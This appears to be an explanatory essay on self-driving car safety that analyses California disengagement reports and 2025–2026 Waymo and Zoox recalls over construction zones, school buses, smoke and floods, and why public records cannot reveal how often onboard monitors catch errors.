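Companies that test automated cars in California must report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the driver. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016. The data came from 144 cars that drove 1.1 million miles, mostly Waymo's, and they describe an early stage of the technology.

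The researchers attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to machine learning, with about 44 percent due to perception and 20 percent to planning. They attributed another 33.6 percent to the computing system, which includes sensor and processor problems as well as software that hung or crashed. They labeled watchdog errors separately, but the text gives no percentage for them, so it is unclear how much of the 33.6 percent came from hangs, crashes and watchdog errors.

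A program sorted the reports by matching keywords in short descriptions. In one Nissan report, a software module "froze", and the program classed this as a computing fault. In another, the car had not detected the vehicle ahead, and the program classed this under machine learning. The study also put undetected roadworks and sun glare under perception.

Four companies supplied usable causes for the breakdown by manufacturer. The percentages and counts below come from Banerjee and colleagues:

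| Company | Disengagements | Machine learning | Computing system | Started by the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 88% | 12% | Not given |
| Waymo | 464 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Nissan | 135 | 86% | 14% | 54% |

Together these companies had 1,431 disengagements, of which 64 percent fell under machine learning and 33 percent under computing. These shares are almost identical to the study's overall figures, so the 64 percent appears to be based on about a quarter of the 5,328 reports. The breakdown omits Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which filed nearly two thirds of all the reports. Volkswagen accounts for almost half of the computing faults, and without it the computing share falls from 33 to 22 percent.

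The car started every disengagement that Volkswagen reported, so the company's figures are what one would expect if a car's own checks find mainly computing faults. But Volkswagen may have reported only the cases in which the car asked the driver to take over.

On average, the car started 48 percent of disengagements. This figure does not measure the share of errors the car caught, because the other disengagements include cases where cautious drivers took over while the software was working correctly, and cases where drivers acted before a monitor had time to. Errors that neither the car nor the driver noticed are not counted.

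Later reports have similar weaknesses. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 6,584 reports for 2023 and found only 312 distinct descriptions, so companies used each one 21 times on average. Ward attributed 1,926 disengagements, or 29 percent, to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Stock sentences from a few companies could account for much of that number. The 29 percent isn't comparable with the earlier 64 percent, because the companies and the categories differ.

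Ward also reviews the studies in between. One, covering data up to 2019, found that disengagements started by the car became rarer as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers remained common. Another, with data up to 2020, found that test drivers started 80 percent of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough. Companies may have fixed the faults their software could detect but not the ones it missed. Driver caution would produce the same pattern, and the disengagement descriptions lack the detail needed to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated tests found that many did not contain enough information to reconstruct the events.

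### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The first three rows come from the company's filing for its first recall over the problem, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from a second recall in November, which Wilkins describes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

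| Date | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Car passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed off with cones |

After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. When the problem returned in the autumn, Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

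The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police forming a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no final remedy apart from keeping the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November.

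The filing for the first recall attributes the May events to wrongly giving priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car did not recognise the zone, its perception was wrong, and a second source of information could have revealed the error. If it recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, its perception may have been correct, and only a check on the trajectory could have caught the mistake. The filing does not give the number of cars that failed in each way or mention late or damaged data.

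The ramp closures in the Phoenix events were planned, so a check could have compared the car's route with a list of closed ramps, without needing a camera. Waymo made operational changes of this kind and added more help from remote staff. A list of planned closures does not cover roadworks that start early or cones that police put out after a crash.

Waymo says a separate validation layer checks every trajectory, but its filing does not mention that layer. It is therefore unknown whether the layer approved these paths, lacked the information to reject them, or raised an alarm that had no effect.

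The 13 events in the first filing happened on only three days. All the cars ran similar software, so a closure that misled one car could mislead the next. Events on the same day, like consecutive frames, may therefore not be independent trials. But each event is a separate danger to road workers, which is a reason to share data from the first car's encounter with the rest of the fleet quickly.

### A school-bus fix under investigation

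In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path.

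The cars had already responded to the bus, so the cause was not late data or a missed object. A simple output check could have helped by keeping a car that had stopped for a bus with its signals on from moving until they were off. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars had such a rule. Waymo stated that no collisions occurred and that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. These systems reduce the danger but don't make it legal or safe to pass.

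Waymo finished updating 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025 and said it believed they now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA about five more incidents that month.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

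In this case the car stopped and requested help, but the human fallback failed. A better bus detector might have made the request unnecessary. A rule that the car stays stopped when the remote worker's answer conflicts with its camera data might also have helped, but the account does not show what the car's software had determined about the bus before the request.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of these incidents is not public. Waymo says it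 has had no citations since March.

It is hard to interpret the fact that most incidents came after the fix without knowing their dates and how many buses the cars met. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it may be much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next seven. Sixty percent would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 20 to about 9. The later incidents still show that the update did not end the problem. Some may have had a different cause, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

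### Smoke and floodwater

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Firefighters had not yet placed cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes this as the only such event the company had experienced.

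An input check might have detected the conditions that the car misread. Thick smoke should reduce the number of sharp edges in an image, as the tape over the drone's lens did. But a threshold sensitive enough to detect thin smoke may also be triggered by steam from a manhole, and the car would then stop for both.

Zoox wrote that its new software "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so the car already had some ability to do this. In the filing, Zoox does not say whether the car missed the smoke, detected it too late, or detected it but responded too weakly. Zoox also leaves out the car's speed and the time between entering the smoke and braking, so outsiders cannot work out how early an alarm would have had to come.

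The scene was also a bad place to stop. A week before the recall became public, the top US car-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads shows more clearly that a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On faster roads, a car could detect a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Fixing this requires a stricter rule for how the car responds, not another detector, because the car has already detected the water.

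### Why the records cannot give a catch rate

When a monitor detects a pedestrian that the perception system missed and the car brakes in time, there is usually no crash to investigate and no defect to recall. Because of this selection effect, the public record contains mostly failures that got past the checks, along with false alarms that annoyed or endangered someone.

The size of the effect is unknown, and it can hide almost any difference between monitors. Suppose one in ten missed errors leads to an incident that becomes public. Three very different fleets would then have the same public record:

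| Model errors | Share the monitor catches | Errors missed | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 10 |

The chance that a missed error becomes public also depends on the kind of error. The school bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so someone outside the company has a recording if a car drives on too soon. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, there may be no evidence that anyone looks at. Counting recalls by cause would therefore overstate the share of errors that people outside the company can see.

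Companies also decide how much to explain. The US recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Tesla filled it in, but Zoox left it blank in its smoke filing, as did Waymo in its filings on construction zones and school buses, although Waymo explained the school-bus problem elsewhere on the form. Banerjee and colleagues point out that in California, companies can interpret "failure" and "safe operation" differently, which may lead them to report too few disengagements.

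An operator that wanted to publish a catch rate could have people label a random sample of its recordings, including drives where nothing seemed to go wrong.
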